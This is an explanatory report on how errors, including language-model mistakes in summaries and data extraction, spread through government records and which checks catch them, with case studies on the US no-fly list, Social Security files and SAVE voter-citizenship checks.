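# How language model errors spread through government records, and which checks catch them

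## How government records are made, copied and checked

Public bodies keep records so that officials can make decisions about people they have never met, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant asylum or let someone board a plane. A record may be a single database field, like a date of birth, or several pages of interview notes. Clerks, nurses and caseworkers used to write nearly all of these records themselves. In the past few years, governments have given part of the work to language models, which are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. The models summarise interviews, draft case notes, extract figures from forms and sort entries into categories. Like clerks, they make mistakes, and these mistakes enter files that other offices copy and rely on.

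### From source document to downstream copy

Suppose Dana Reed starts a new job and reports her pay to the office that handles her benefits. She writes £1,240 a month on a form and attaches a payslip. The form and the payslip are source documents, the original evidence used to make a record. A clerk opens Reed's file in the office's database and mistypes her pay as £1,420. The database is the system of record, the one the organisation treats as authoritative, so the office now treats Reed's pay as £180 a month higher than it is.

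Her benefit falls, and overnight the database also sends her income to the local council. One team there uses it to set her tax discount, and another uses it to decide whether her son gets free school meals, which have an income limit of £1,300. Both teams now hold a downstream copy, which is a copy of a record, or a decision based on it, in another system that does not recheck the source document. The officer who refuses the free meals sees £1,420 on a screen and has no payslip to check it against.

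Several people could have caught this error. The clerk could have reread the form before saving, or a supervisor could have pulled the file a week later and compared the two figures. Reed, the record subject (the person the record describes), might notice the wrong income in her award letter, if the letter includes it and she reads that far. The error is harder to catch once the figure has been copied to other offices. The school-meals officer could phone the benefits office, but would need a reason to doubt the number, and £1,420 is an ordinary wage. If the officer checks with the tax team, the figures will match, but this doesn't confirm the income because both copies come from the same keystroke.

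The clerk's slip is a subtle error, meaning a plausible mistake that a person can find only by comparing the record with its source or other evidence. If the clerk had typed £124,000, somebody would probably have questioned it.

Real systems are less orderly than Reed's. The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes government data as frequently incomplete, inconsistent and hard to share, with manual workarounds still common. A record may therefore be copied by an automatic feed or by a person retyping it from one screen to another, and a correction is not guaranteed to reach every copy that contains the mistake.

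### What a language model adds to the path

A language model produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Officials or their suppliers steer it with a prompt, a written instruction such as "summarise this interview under the following headings". To summarise, the model writes new, shorter text that fits the transcript and the instruction, rather than selecting sentences from the original. Transcription usually starts with a speech-recognition model, which turns sound into the most probable words and may have to guess at a mumbled name. A language model can then tidy the result. To extract a figure, a model returns the value that best fits a field such as "monthly income", from a page that may contain several amounts. To assign a code, it picks the category from a fixed list that best matches a description, so "slipped on wet stairs" becomes the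 code for a fall. In each case the output is a likely answer given the input. That answer is usually right, but the basic procedure does not compare the finished text with the source document, so someone has to add that check.

British public bodies already use models for all of these jobs. A National Audit Office guide lists examples of AI that departments are using or considering, including copying information from application forms into case management systems and summarising meetings. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, is the main approved tool in central government. The guide adds that AI features now run in the background of ordinary software and users don't always notice them, so an official may not know that a model helped produce a document.

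The clearest figures on volume come from the probation service in England and Wales, where a tool called Justice Transcribe transcribes and summarises officers' meetings with the people they supervise. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, the tool has reached over 12,000 probation officers and summarised more than 1.5 million meetings between 7 October 2025 and 14 September 2026. The ministry's earlier *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), published in August, put the total at over 1.2 million by 29 July, so the tool produced roughly 300,000 summaries in the following seven weeks. These figures come from usage logs, which count summaries but don't measure their accuracy. The August release also gives a saving of about 200,000 hours, calculated by multiplying 1.2 million meetings by an assumed ten minutes. The ministry warns that this figure makes no allowance for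 the quality of the summaries.

The UK government's *Prisons and probation* progress page reports "no reported incidents" from the national launch of Justice Transcribe and three other digital services in April 2026. This is mildly encouraging about the software, but it is weak evidence that individual sentences in the notes are accurate, because an error is reported only if someone notices it.

Probation notes are also reused in other records. The Ministry of Justice is piloting the same technology in courts, where draft interview notes are used in preparing pre-sentence reports. Another of its tools, Laurium, extracts structured data from case notes for analysts and policymakers. If some of those notes began as a model's summary, an analyst who checks Laurium's figures against them won't catch errors the first model made.

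Local government also adopted AI early. In 2025, 85 local authorities were using the same AI transcription tool, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article on the Ada Lovelace Institute's research into social work.

The United States has a central list of federal uses of AI, which agencies report to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The list that OMB published in April 2026 has 3,611 entries, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The reported uses include summarisation.

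The number of entries on this list is a poor measure of how much agencies use AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to include uses that are still in development or already retired, and a tool that handles millions of files counts once, as does one that a single team is trying out. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it began to report research projects, as a spokeswoman explained in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Estimates of the list's growth also differ. Global Government Forum puts it at 105% in a year and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) at 69%, apparently because they start from different totals for 2024. Employees' access to chatbots is probably a better indicator. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that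 more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot to at least 10,000 employees, FedScoop reports.

The American list also has incomplete information about checks. Agencies must describe how they test and monitor "high-impact" uses, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some of the required information. A use counts as high-impact only if AI output is the principal basis for a decision. A tool that writes the notes an official uses to make a decision could easily fall outside this definition, even though the notes may be all the official reads.

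Many of these tools do not run on the best model available. Ueland complained that slow purchasing and security reviews often leave agencies with outdated technology, and Brookings observes that much more capable systems may overtake a pilot before it reaches full scale. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports that the British Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews runs on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An error rate for a deployed tool therefore applies to one model, with one prompt, on one kind of document, and does not show how the leading models of late 2026 would do on the same files. The leading models' test scores also do not show how accurately the older model summarised a person's interview.

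### What the errors look like

Suppose Ms Reed tells a benefits adviser, "I started at the bakery in March, but the contract ends in August," and a model writes the note. The note could be wrong in three ways. A substitution replaces a correct detail with a wrong one, as in "Ms Reed started at the bakery in May." An omission leaves out a relevant fact from the source document, as in "Ms Reed started at the bakery in March," which leaves out the contract's end date. A fabrication adds a statement that nothing in the source document supports, as in "Ms Reed started at the bakery in March and has asked for more hours." People often call a fabrication a hallucination when a model writes it.

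Real errors do not always fit neatly into one category. Parker writes that social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers they had caught errors ranging from gibberish around names to false reports of suicidal ideation. Gibberish is obvious, but a false report of suicidal ideation is harder to classify. It could be fabrication, or it could start with a misheard phrase, which would make it closer to substitution, and a reader could not tell which from the note alone. Parker also suggests that social workers might find a persistent low-level gender bias in summaries harder to spot than plain inaccuracy. That seems right, since each sentence of a biased summary might be defensible by itself.

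Typing errors are often easier to see than model errors. A misspelled surname looks odd, and simple software rules can reject a date in the thirteenth month. Typists can also make subtle errors, such as the swapped digits in Reed's income, so the difference is one of degree. But a model's output is normally fluent, even when it is wrong. The false sentence about Reed wanting more hours is as grammatical and professional in tone as the true one beside it, so a reader who relies on noticing that something looks off has very few clues.

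A model can also repeat a mistake more widely than a clerk can. A clerk who misunderstands a box on a form will get it wrong across one caseload, while colleagues get it right, and someone may eventually notice the mismatch. An office that uses one model and one prompt may have no such mismatch to notice. If the prompt asks for "income" without specifying before or after tax, the model may take the wrong figure from thousands of payslips. Once someone understands a regular mistake like this, the office can search for every affected file and run them again. But models also make irregular mistakes, and can give different answers to the same input on different occasions, which leaves no pattern to search for.

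Omissions are the hardest errors to find by reading, because they leave no trace in the text. "Ms Reed started at the bakery in March" is true and seems complete, so nobody has a reason to ask about August. The only way to find the gap is to go back to the recording or transcript, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Parker reports that some social workers in the Ada Lovelace research spent a few minutes checking a transcript or summary, while others spent hours.

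### Checks, and what happens after one succeeds

In a per-record check, an office checks every record before anyone saves or uses it, such as by requiring the caseworker to read and approve each summary. In a sample audit, the office checks a few selected records to estimate the error rate of all of them. A check's detection rate is the share of existing errors that it finds.

An invented example shows how per-record checks and sample audits differ. Suppose a tool writes 10,000 summaries and 400 of them contain one error each. A per-record check that detects 75% of errors finds 300 and misses 100. A sample audit of 200 summaries would find about eight errors if the auditors missed nothing, and correcting those would leave about 392 in the files. The audit provides an estimated error rate of around 4%, with a range of about 2% to 8% for a sample of that size. Managers can use that estimate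 to decide whether the tool is fit for use, but the audit does almost nothing for people whose files were not sampled.

Auditors also miss some errors. If they miss half, they will report an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%, and a larger sample will not fix that. The share of errors caught is usually unknown in routine work, because an office that has found 300 errors cannot tell from that number whether there were 400 or 4,000. To measure it, the office has to plant known errors among the records, or compare a batch with its source documents far more carefully than the ordinary check does.

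Checks on individual records mostly depend on a person reading what a machine has written. That person can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own checking or contrary evidence, which psychologists have studied in experiments. A caseworker who has approved fifty good summaries in a row has some reason to trust the next one, but that trust makes the caseworker less likely to open the transcript and check it.

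Once someone finds an error, it still has to be corrected in the system of record, from which the copies are made. Suppose Reed does read her award letter, sees that £1,420 is wrong and calls the benefits office. The adviser might add "client disputes income figure" to the file but leave the income field unchanged. The next overnight transfer would then send out £1,420 again.

The copies must then be corrected separately. If the overnight transfer carries only new claims, the council keeps the old figure until someone reports the correction. Correcting the figure also doesn't reverse decisions already based on it. Even if the school-meals team replaces £1,420 with £1,240, Reed's son will not get lunch until an officer reopens the application. And if the council's system sends its data back to the benefits office, the wrong income can overwrite the right one months after everyone involved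 thought the error was fixed.

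## A wrongly completed form on the US no-fly list

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, California, filled in a watchlist form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. He misread the instructions and ticked the wrong boxes, unintentionally putting her on the no-fly list. No language model was involved, but the error looked plausible and other agencies received it as fact.

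Most of what the public knows about the mistake comes from a lawsuit that Ibrahim filed in January 2006. It led to the first trial about the no-fly list, in December 2013. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened in his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014).

### The form

The form listed six databases under a recommendation that "the subject NOT be entered into the following selected terrorist screening databases". An agent therefore had to tick the databases that a person should be kept out of, but Kelley ticked the ones he wanted Ibrahim entered into.

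| List | Use | Kelley's box | What he intended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASS | Screening visa applicants | Ticked | On | Off |
| IBIS | Border inspection | Blank | Off | On |
| No-fly list | Barring people from flights | Blank | Off | On |
| Selectee list | Extra screening at airports | Ticked | On | Off |
| TUSCAN | Sending names to Canada | Ticked | On | Off |
| TACTICS | Sending names to Australia | Ticked | On | Off |

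A tick on most forms selects something, but on this one a word in capitals reversed its meaning. The Ninth Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states, reproduced a blank copy in a later ruling. The form's other instructions, which were no clearer, told agents to "nominate" the databases that a person should not enter, although agents normally nominate people for inclusion. If an agent skipped the question and ticked nothing, the person went on every appropriate list by default.

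A reversed form also looked like a correct one. Every combination of ticks was valid, so a clerk entering the form had no reason to question it, and only Kelley knew which lists he meant. The same misreading could ground someone when the agent wanted only mild measures, or leave someone free to fly when the agent wanted them grounded.

The form's wording may be only part of the explanation. The Ninth Circuit also mentioned poor training, the lack of any cross-check and possible anti-Muslim bias, but did not choose among them. Alsup accepted Kelley's testimony that he had simply made a mistake, and found that race, religion and ethnicity had not motivated it. Alsup made no finding on why the FBI had taken an interest in Ibrahim.

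### From the airport to the visa office

Kelley's nomination went into the Terrorist Screening Database, the central US watchlist. The Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI administers, manages the database and exports names from it to lists that other agencies run. Airlines have access to the no-fly list and must refuse to board anyone on it.

On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter on her way to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. At around the same time the screening centre determined that she should not have been on the no-fly list and removed her from it. She flew the next day with a boarding pass marked for extra screening.

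Kelley's ticks should have kept Ibrahim off the selectee list and the visa database, but Alsup also found that she "remained" on both after the screening centre took her off the no-fly list. He did not explain how she got on them. Someone may have worked out what Kelley meant and entered that instead, but this is a guess.

On 3 January an official in the State Department's visa office emailed a colleague about a stack of pending visa revocations, including Ibrahim's. The revocations were based on entries in the FBI file that Kelley's form fed, and the official complained that the entries contained "virtually no derogatory information". To find out why the FBI was investigating each person, the official would have had to phone the individual agents, but had no time for that and did not expect them to call back promptly, if at all. The office decided to treat the opening of an investigation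 as reason enough to revoke a visa, and the department revoked Ibrahim's on 31 January. In February a department official explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa.

The department also added its own warning about her to the visa database, for whoever handled her next application. Ibrahim learned of the revocation in March, when airline staff in Kuala Lumpur refused to let her board a flight to visit a gravely ill Stanford adviser.

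### What the court traced to the boxes

Summaries of the case tend to treat these events as one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, for example, attributes the visa revocation to Kelley's error spreading through other databases. Alsup firmly attributed only the arrest and detention to the wrong boxes. He called the later trouble in 2005 "suspicious" and thought it reasonable for Ibrahim to suspect a connection, but the trial evidence never established what information the revocation was based on.

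The emails suggest that the boxes had little to do with Ibrahim losing her visa. The visa office acted because the FBI had an open investigation, and Kelley had meant to put her in both the central database and the visa one. If he had completed the form correctly, she would probably have caught her flight to Hawaii and still lost her visa. The visa office made a different mistake by relying on an FBI entry without knowing what evidence, if any, supported it.

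Alsup found that the visa refusals of 2009 and 2013 had grounds separate from Kelley's mistaken nomination. Ibrahim had applied both times so that she could attend her own case. In 2009 a consular officer refused her under a section of immigration law on terrorist activities and wrote "(Terrorist)" beside it on the form. Alsup read the classified information behind both refusals and found that, if accurate, it justified them.

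Yet the government conceded at trial that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security and never had been. Both positions can be true because some of the section's nine grounds do not depend on the applicant being dangerous. One covers the spouses and children of certain excluded people. Alsup ordered the government to tell Ibrahim which ground it had used, but he did not name it publicly.

Her watchlist entries kept changing in the meantime. In February 2006, two weeks after she sued, a government agent asked for her removal from every watchlist because the FBI had closed the case and found "no nexus to terrorism", but she stayed in the central database until September. Officials put her back in March 2007, removed her in May, and relisted her in October 2009 under a secret exception to the usual standard of evidence. That entry went only to the visa and border databases. The trial produced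 no explanation for the 2007 changes, so an outsider cannot tell whether they were decisions or further mistakes.

### Who could have caught it

Kelley had the best chance to catch the error. In December 2004, about a month after completing the form, he interviewed Ibrahim and asked about her planned trip to Hawaii. If he had checked her entry in the database, he would have seen that she was on the no-fly list.

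The visa officials could have phoned the agent, but they would have asked about his investigation, and the boxes on the form might never have come up. The Ninth Circuit found no sign of a routine check that an agent's form matched what the agent intended.

A review at the point of use did work. When an agency comes across someone who seems to match a watchlist entry, it refers the match to the screening centre, which checks the record again. That review probably explains why the centre spotted the wrong listing so quickly in January 2005, though the police had already handcuffed Ibrahim by then. The centre corrected the no-fly entry, but nobody told Kelley. He learned of his mistake in September 2013, almost nine years after making it, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him at a deposition before the trial.

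Kelley's ignorance also mattered for other people because, as the Ninth Circuit pointed out, an agent who misread the form once had probably misread it on other occasions. Even after the deposition, he did not review his old nominations, hoping that this was his only mistake. Anyone else he listed by accident would have had to find out at an airport, as Ibrahim did.

Other evidence from the period suggests that the watchlists contained many errors. Alsup cited a 2007 Justice Department audit in which 38% of 105 records had errors or inconsistencies that the screening centre's own quality checks had missed. The centre reviewed the entire no-fly list between July 2006 and January 2007, and concluded that it should shrink from 71,872 records to 34,230. Some of those removals may reflect stricter criteria or new information, so the drop does not measure the error rate. But it seems unlikely that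 anyone had been checking entries closely before the review.

### What secrecy did to detection

Agencies do not tell people that they are on a watchlist. Ibrahim would have objected at once, but she had no chance to until the airline called the police. Even then, she knew only that she was on some list. Kelley knew which lists he had meant to choose, but not what had happened to her. The two could have exposed the mistake in a short conversation, but it took a lawsuit to bring the facts together.

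Ibrahim first tried the official route, sending a complaint form in March 2005 to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for airport security. Almost a year later, the TSA replied that it had modified her records "[w]here it has been determined that a correction to records is warranted", which would be true whether or not staff had corrected anything.

The reviewers behind such letters worked from existing records, did no new fieldwork, and did not have to contact the agency that had nominated the person. This method can catch a listing made without evidence, but a reviewer who sees a validly completed form has no particular reason to suspect that the agent meant the opposite.

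Alsup ruled that the procedure violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment when the government takes away someone's liberty. Courts assess due process by weighing the person's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of error together with the value of extra safeguards. Ibrahim had lost her freedom to travel and had been detained for two hours. The government had no interest in keeping someone it considered harmless off planes, and it had conceded the error. In its letter, the TSA did not tell her whether her files had contained mistakes or whether anyone had corrected all the copies.

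The government's strongest argument was that advance notice would help terrorists plan around the lists. Alsup agreed, and held that a court can intervene only after a listing has caused concrete harm, such as a traveler being refused boarding. The government also argued that its internal oversight protected people enough. In *A Game-Changing Ruling in the No-Fly List Case*, Kahn (2014), a law professor who had testified for Ibrahim, called this the government's "core position". The government further argued that a foreigner who had left the country voluntarily could not bring constitutional claims, but the Ninth Circuit rejected this in 2012 because Ibrahim had substantial ties to the United States.

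Finally, the government asked Alsup to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not defend itself without revealing state secrets, although it had earlier assured him that it would not rely on evidence it was withholding. He went ahead using unclassified evidence, but had to clear the courtroom at least ten times. The government did not acknowledge that it had listed Ibrahim inadvertently until May 2013, after Alsup ordered it to disclose her watchlist history. Alsup accepted that harder cases would involve real intelligence sources, but found that revealing Kelley's mistake had exposed no worthwhile methods or sources.

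### Correcting every copy

The government said it had found and fixed the mistake within days of the airport incident, according to Just Security's *A Terrorist Watchlist Error Revealed*. Alsup acknowledged that this might be partly true, but doubted that the fix had reached every database, because correcting the central database did not automatically remove data it had already exported. The State Department kept its own visa database, so a wrong entry sent there in 2004 could survive. That database also took in records from a Homeland Security system, so bad information could enter that way too.

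He therefore ordered the government to search ten named lists and databases by 15 April 2014. In each one, officials had to delete every reference to the mistaken designations or add a correction in the same paragraph, stating that the designations were wrong and that nobody should rely on them. Otherwise, an official might act on an entry without opening a note stored elsewhere in the file. To use the lists that Kelley had originally intended, agencies would have to make a new nomination.

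Officials then had to certify the work under oath and describe the steps they had taken for each list. A reply as vague as the TSA's would not have met that requirement. The government also had to tell Ibrahim that she was off the no-fly list and had been since 2005. It had objected that telling her was pointless while she had no visa, but Alsup thought she was entitled to deal with one obstacle at a time.

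Alsup had no proof that stale copies remained. He reasoned that if the records were already clean, another check would do no harm. That is easy to accept for one person, but it would be a much bigger job to check everyone in a database that was growing by more than 20,000 records a month around 2007. The order also bound only American agencies. The government refused to disclose how Canada and Australia used the names it sent them, and according to the Ninth Circuit, it shared the central database with 22 foreign governments.

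Another record error surfaced during the trial. Ibrahim's eldest daughter, an American citizen, was due to testify but did not get on her flight from Kuala Lumpur. Her entry in the central database flagged her for possible exclusion under immigration rules that do not apply to citizens. Border officials realised within six minutes that she appeared to be a citizen, yet the airline still received an email headed "possible no board request". Her mother's lawyers told Alsup on the first morning of the trial. Officials added her citizenship to the database that day, but few people with a wrong record have a federal judge already asking about it.

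### Later rulings

The later appeals were about legal fees and did not change the correction order. Ibrahim's lawyers had worked without pay and asked for about $3.6 million, of which Alsup awarded roughly $420,000. In 2019 an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out that award and told him to reconsider whether the government had acted in bad faith, including by defending the listing after it knew of the mistake. Three judges dissented in part. They thought Alsup was better placed to judge the government's conduct, and stressed that one employee's mistake had caused the listing at a time when agencies had no uniform standard.

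The government took the dispute to the Supreme Court. In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2019), the Department of Justice defended Alsup's original finding of good faith and accused the panel of misstating the record and the law. The court declined to hear the case that October. By then the government's lawyers had spent at least 13,400 hours on the case, which established that an agent had ticked the wrong boxes.

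Ibrahim's case did help other travellers. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon drew on it when it ruled that the redress procedure also failed American citizens and permanent residents. The government has since allowed some categories of people to challenge their no-fly status. Ibrahim herself still could not get a visa in January 2019, according to *Plaintiff in first no-fly trial wins another appeal on attorneys' fees* (Papers, Please!, 2019).

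## Wrong death and citizenship entries in US Social Security files

Kelley's form put one person on the wrong lists. Errors in the Numident, the master file of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), can affect far more people because other agencies and companies take data from it in bulk. The Numident has a record for each person assigned a Social Security number, according to the League of Women Voters (2025), a civic group that is suing over one use of the file. Each record includes the person's name, date and place of birth, citizenship and, once they die, date of death.

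A death entry is wrong if someone records it against a living person's Social Security number. A citizenship entry can be correct when a clerk makes it but become wrong years later if the person naturalises and nobody updates the file.

### Living people recorded as dead

The SSA needs to know about deaths so it can stop paying benefits. Relatives, funeral homes, state registries, banks and other federal agencies send it about three million death reports a year. If a clerk mistypes a digit, or enters a widow's number instead of her late husband's, the wrong entry still has a valid Social Security number and a believable date of death.

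In March 2025 the agency said that less than a third of 1% of death reports needed correcting, which works out at under 10,000 people a year. Its independent inspector general reported in 2011 that it had published the details of more than 36,000 living people as dead between May 2007 and April 2010, or about 1,000 a month. Neither figure includes mistakes that nobody has found. Pensioners tend to notice soon because their payments stop, but a healthy 30-year-old might not find out until a lender refuses a loan.

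In a hypothetical case, Maria Ortiz, a retired teacher, loses her husband, and a clerk records his death under her Social Security number instead of his. The SSA stops her pension. The Treasury asks her bank to return any payments made since the supposed date of death, and the bank takes the money from her account. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, relies on the same date and ends her coverage, and her pharmacy rejects the next claim.

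The SSA also exports death entries to a separate list, the Death Master File. Federal agencies that pay benefits can receive the full version, and the Commerce Department sells a limited one to approved subscribers such as banks, insurers and credit bureaus. A credit bureau marks Ortiz as deceased, and a card company that has never dealt with the SSA closes her account.

Ortiz takes her identity papers to a Social Security office, where a clerk removes the date of death. The next update to the exported list includes an instruction for subscribers to delete her entry. But the SSA can't delete the entry from subscribers' databases, and a company that got it from a subscriber has to wait for that subscriber to pass on the change. Someone also has to reopen her card account and her insurance. The agency gives people in her position a letter to show to banks, doctors and anyone else who thinks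 they are dead, so they have to do much of the work of correcting the copies themselves.

### How citizenship entries go stale

Immigrants often get a Social Security number when they start work, years before they become citizens. The Numident then correctly records them as noncitizens. When they naturalise, the immigration service records the change, but the Numident may not. According to MALDEF (2025), a Latino civil rights organisation, the SSA told a voting-rights group in 2023 that it keeps only a "snapshot" of people's citizenship at the time they dealt with the agency. CBPP, a Washington think tank, explains that for many years the file showed a naturalisation only after the new citizen had taken proof to a local office. The number keeps working either way, so many people have little reason to make the trip.

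An official needs evidence newer than the original application for a Social Security number, such as a passport or a naturalisation certificate, to detect an outdated citizenship entry. Comparing the entry with the application won't expose the problem, because both list the person as a noncitizen.

CBPP notes that the SSA did not require evidence of citizenship for numbers issued before 1972 and did not consistently collect citizenship information until 1981. The agency built the file to run a pension system, and these records were usually good enough for that purpose.

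Texas had already flagged citizens as possible noncitizens by checking voters against outdated data. In 2019 the state announced that 95,000 registered voters might be noncitizens, and that more than half of them had voted. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that many were naturalised citizens with outdated records, and that the state settled a lawsuit by agreeing to new procedures.

### From benefit checks to voter rolls

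The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) belongs to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Agencies used it mostly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Election officials could use it too, but they had to pay, search for one person at a time and supply an immigration number, which voters do not give when they register. According to the Fair Elections Center, a voting-rights group, users had to send a case to a manual reviewer if SAVE could not confirm the person's citizenship.

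In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data. USCIS connected SAVE to the Numident, so a state could upload its whole voter roll and search by full or partial Social Security number. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026) obtained a recording in which David Jennings, a USCIS official, said of the new version, "We tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks." In its May announcement, USCIS (2025) described SAVE as "a single, reliable source" for verifying immigration status and citizenship.

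SAVE checks the Social Security entry first. If that entry indicates that a voter is not a citizen, DHS searches other databases for newer information. In principle this should catch an outdated entry, but the second search often has to match records that share no identifier. A USCIS official told Missouri that some of the most accurate data, in DHS's own files, still could not be searched without an immigration number. SAVE also had no passport data when the first states uploaded their voter rolls.

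By July 2026, 25 states had checked more than 68 million registrations and reported 28,000 noncitizens, according to The Daily Signal's *After DHS Release of Noncitizens on Voter Rolls, How Have States Responded?* Only ten of those states had finished processing their results, so the 28,000 probably includes many people nobody had investigated yet. The revamped tool is also supposed to flag dead voters (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*), which could bring errors in death records to election offices too.

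### Why a low error rate can produce mostly false flags

Suppose a state has one million registered voters, 0.1% of whom are noncitizens, and a tool flags every noncitizen but also wrongly flags 0.5% of citizens. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for SAVE.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Noncitizens | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
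| All voters | 5,995 | 994,005 | 1,000,000 |

The tool correctly classifies 99.5% of citizens, yet 4,995 of the 5,995 people it flags, about five in six, are citizens. Citizens outnumber noncitizens 999 to 1, so a 0.5% error rate among citizens produces more flags than there are noncitizens.

Let *p* be the share of voters who are noncitizens, *f* the share of citizens wrongly flagged and *d* the share of noncitizens correctly flagged. The share of flags that are false is then *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. If the tool finds only half of the noncitizens (*d* = 0.5), the false share rises from 83% to 91%. Even if it finds all of them (*d* = 1), the false share would fall to about half only if the error rate among citizens fell to 0.1%, the same as the share of noncitizens on the roll.

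The average also doesn't show which citizens the errors affect. If 50,000 of the citizens in this example had naturalised, and all the false flags came from outdated entries about them, one in ten naturalised citizens would get a false flag, while citizens born in the United States would get none.

### What happened in Texas

Texas ran its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced 2,724 potential noncitizens in October 2025, as KERA News (2025) reported. The secretary of state's office did not review the flagged names before sending them to county officials. A spokeswoman said the office was not an investigative agency.

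County officials used several kinds of evidence, and the most useful was often held by the Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences. The department keeps copies of the passports and other documents that applicants show, and hundreds of the flagged voters had registered through it. Travis County asked the state to check its 97 flagged voters against these records, and 11 had already proved their citizenship. In Potter County, three of the nine flagged voters had done so.

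Other counties simply wrote to the voters. In Denton County, 12 of 84 flagged people had sent proof of citizenship by early 2026. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. In those 14 cases, SAVE had found a real mistake in the county's own records. The status of the other 58 people was unclear. Frank Phillips, the county's elections administrator, removed those who missed the deadline but suspected that most people on the list were citizens.

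The state could have checked the licence records first. Christina Adkins, the state's elections director, told county officials that her office had not expected much difference, because the licensing department also uses SAVE. Votebeat's *Texas is cross-referencing its list of potential noncitizen voters with driver's license records* (2026) reports that she also cited time constraints. Department staff have to check each record by hand, and federal law was about to stop counties from removing voters in bulk before the March primary.

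In May 2026 the state asked for a check of all 2,724 names, and the department finished it in about six weeks. Jane Nelson, then secretary of state, had told USCIS in April that some driving licence records also gave the wrong current citizenship status.

In September, Texas reported that it had confirmed 578 of the flagged voters as citizens and referred 117 cases of potential noncitizen voting to the attorney general (Contreras, 2026, *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting*). The state's press release, quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026), attributes 506 of the 578 confirmations to passport information that DHS added to SAVE after the first run. So a federal database already held evidence of citizenship for most of these people when Texas flagged them.

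At least 21% of the flags were false. The true share could be higher, because a citizen who ignored the letter and had no passport or licence documents on file would still count as a potential noncitizen. When ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from 97 counties in early 2026, just over 5% of flagged voters had proved to be citizens. The 21% figure is later and covers the whole state, so the two are not strictly comparable, but much of the increase came from better evidence about the same list.

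More than 117 of the 2,724 may have been noncitizens, because the referrals cover only people who may have voted, and a noncitizen can be on the roll without having voted. SAVE's 578 known false flags amount to about 0.003% of the 18 million voters on the roll, a much lower rate than that of the invented tool above, but they mean that at least one in five of its flags was wrong.

The proportion of wrong flags was much higher in one Arizona review. SAVE flagged 137 people in Maricopa County, 60 of whom had voted. The county attorney investigated those 60 and found that 52 were citizens and eight were not, according to Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026). This does not give an error rate for the other 77, who had no voting record and may have differed in other ways.

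### The required follow-up

A USCIS fact sheet tells states not to treat a SAVE result as conclusive. If SAVE can't verify someone's citizenship, the state must take further steps, such as contacting the person and letting them provide documents, according to Biometric Update's *USCIS expands program to verify voter citizenship using partial Social Security numbers*. Brian Broderick, who runs the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, admitted that the system cannot always find the latest information on people born abroad, but said it was up to states what to do with the results.

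Texas counties cancelled the registrations of people who did not answer a letter within 30 days, though some officials chose not to. A missing reply is poor evidence of citizenship status, since the letter may have gone to an old address. The Texas Tribune reports that these voters could get their registration back at once by showing proof of citizenship at an election office or polling place, which limits the harm only for people who have the document with them.

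Missouri acted even sooner, telling local officials to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote while the state checked the results. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, received a list of 74 people. The second person's registration form had the initials of one of her employees, who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. Clerks elsewhere recognised neighbours and colleagues on their lists. Local knowledge like this is a good check, but a clerk in a large county will know few of the people on a list.

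### Corrections after the flags went out

In November 2025, USCIS wrote to Missouri and four other states that it had wrongly identified some voters as noncitizens, and attached new results. Missouri's lists shrank again in January, after SAVE gained access to passport data. St. Louis County's list went from 691 names to 133, and Boone County's from 74 to 33. The state told counties to restore the voting rights of people it had flagged in error.

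Texas had more trouble getting updates. In her April letter, Nelson asked USCIS to tell her office if it later confirmed the citizenship of anyone it had identified as a noncitizen. Her office had received no reply by mid-July, according to a July 2026 Votebeat report. That summer, after the licence check, Adkins told counties to reinstate any confirmed citizens they had removed. The president of the county election officials' association said there was still no exact count of the citizens who had lost their registrations.

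Records outside the voter roll also needed correcting. According to Broderick, a noncitizen flag leads to a referral to DHS, which may open a criminal investigation. A county clerk who restores someone's registration has no obvious way to withdraw that referral. Adding passport data to SAVE lets it override a stale entry in the Numident but doesn't update the entry, so another system that reads only the Social Security data will still get the old one.

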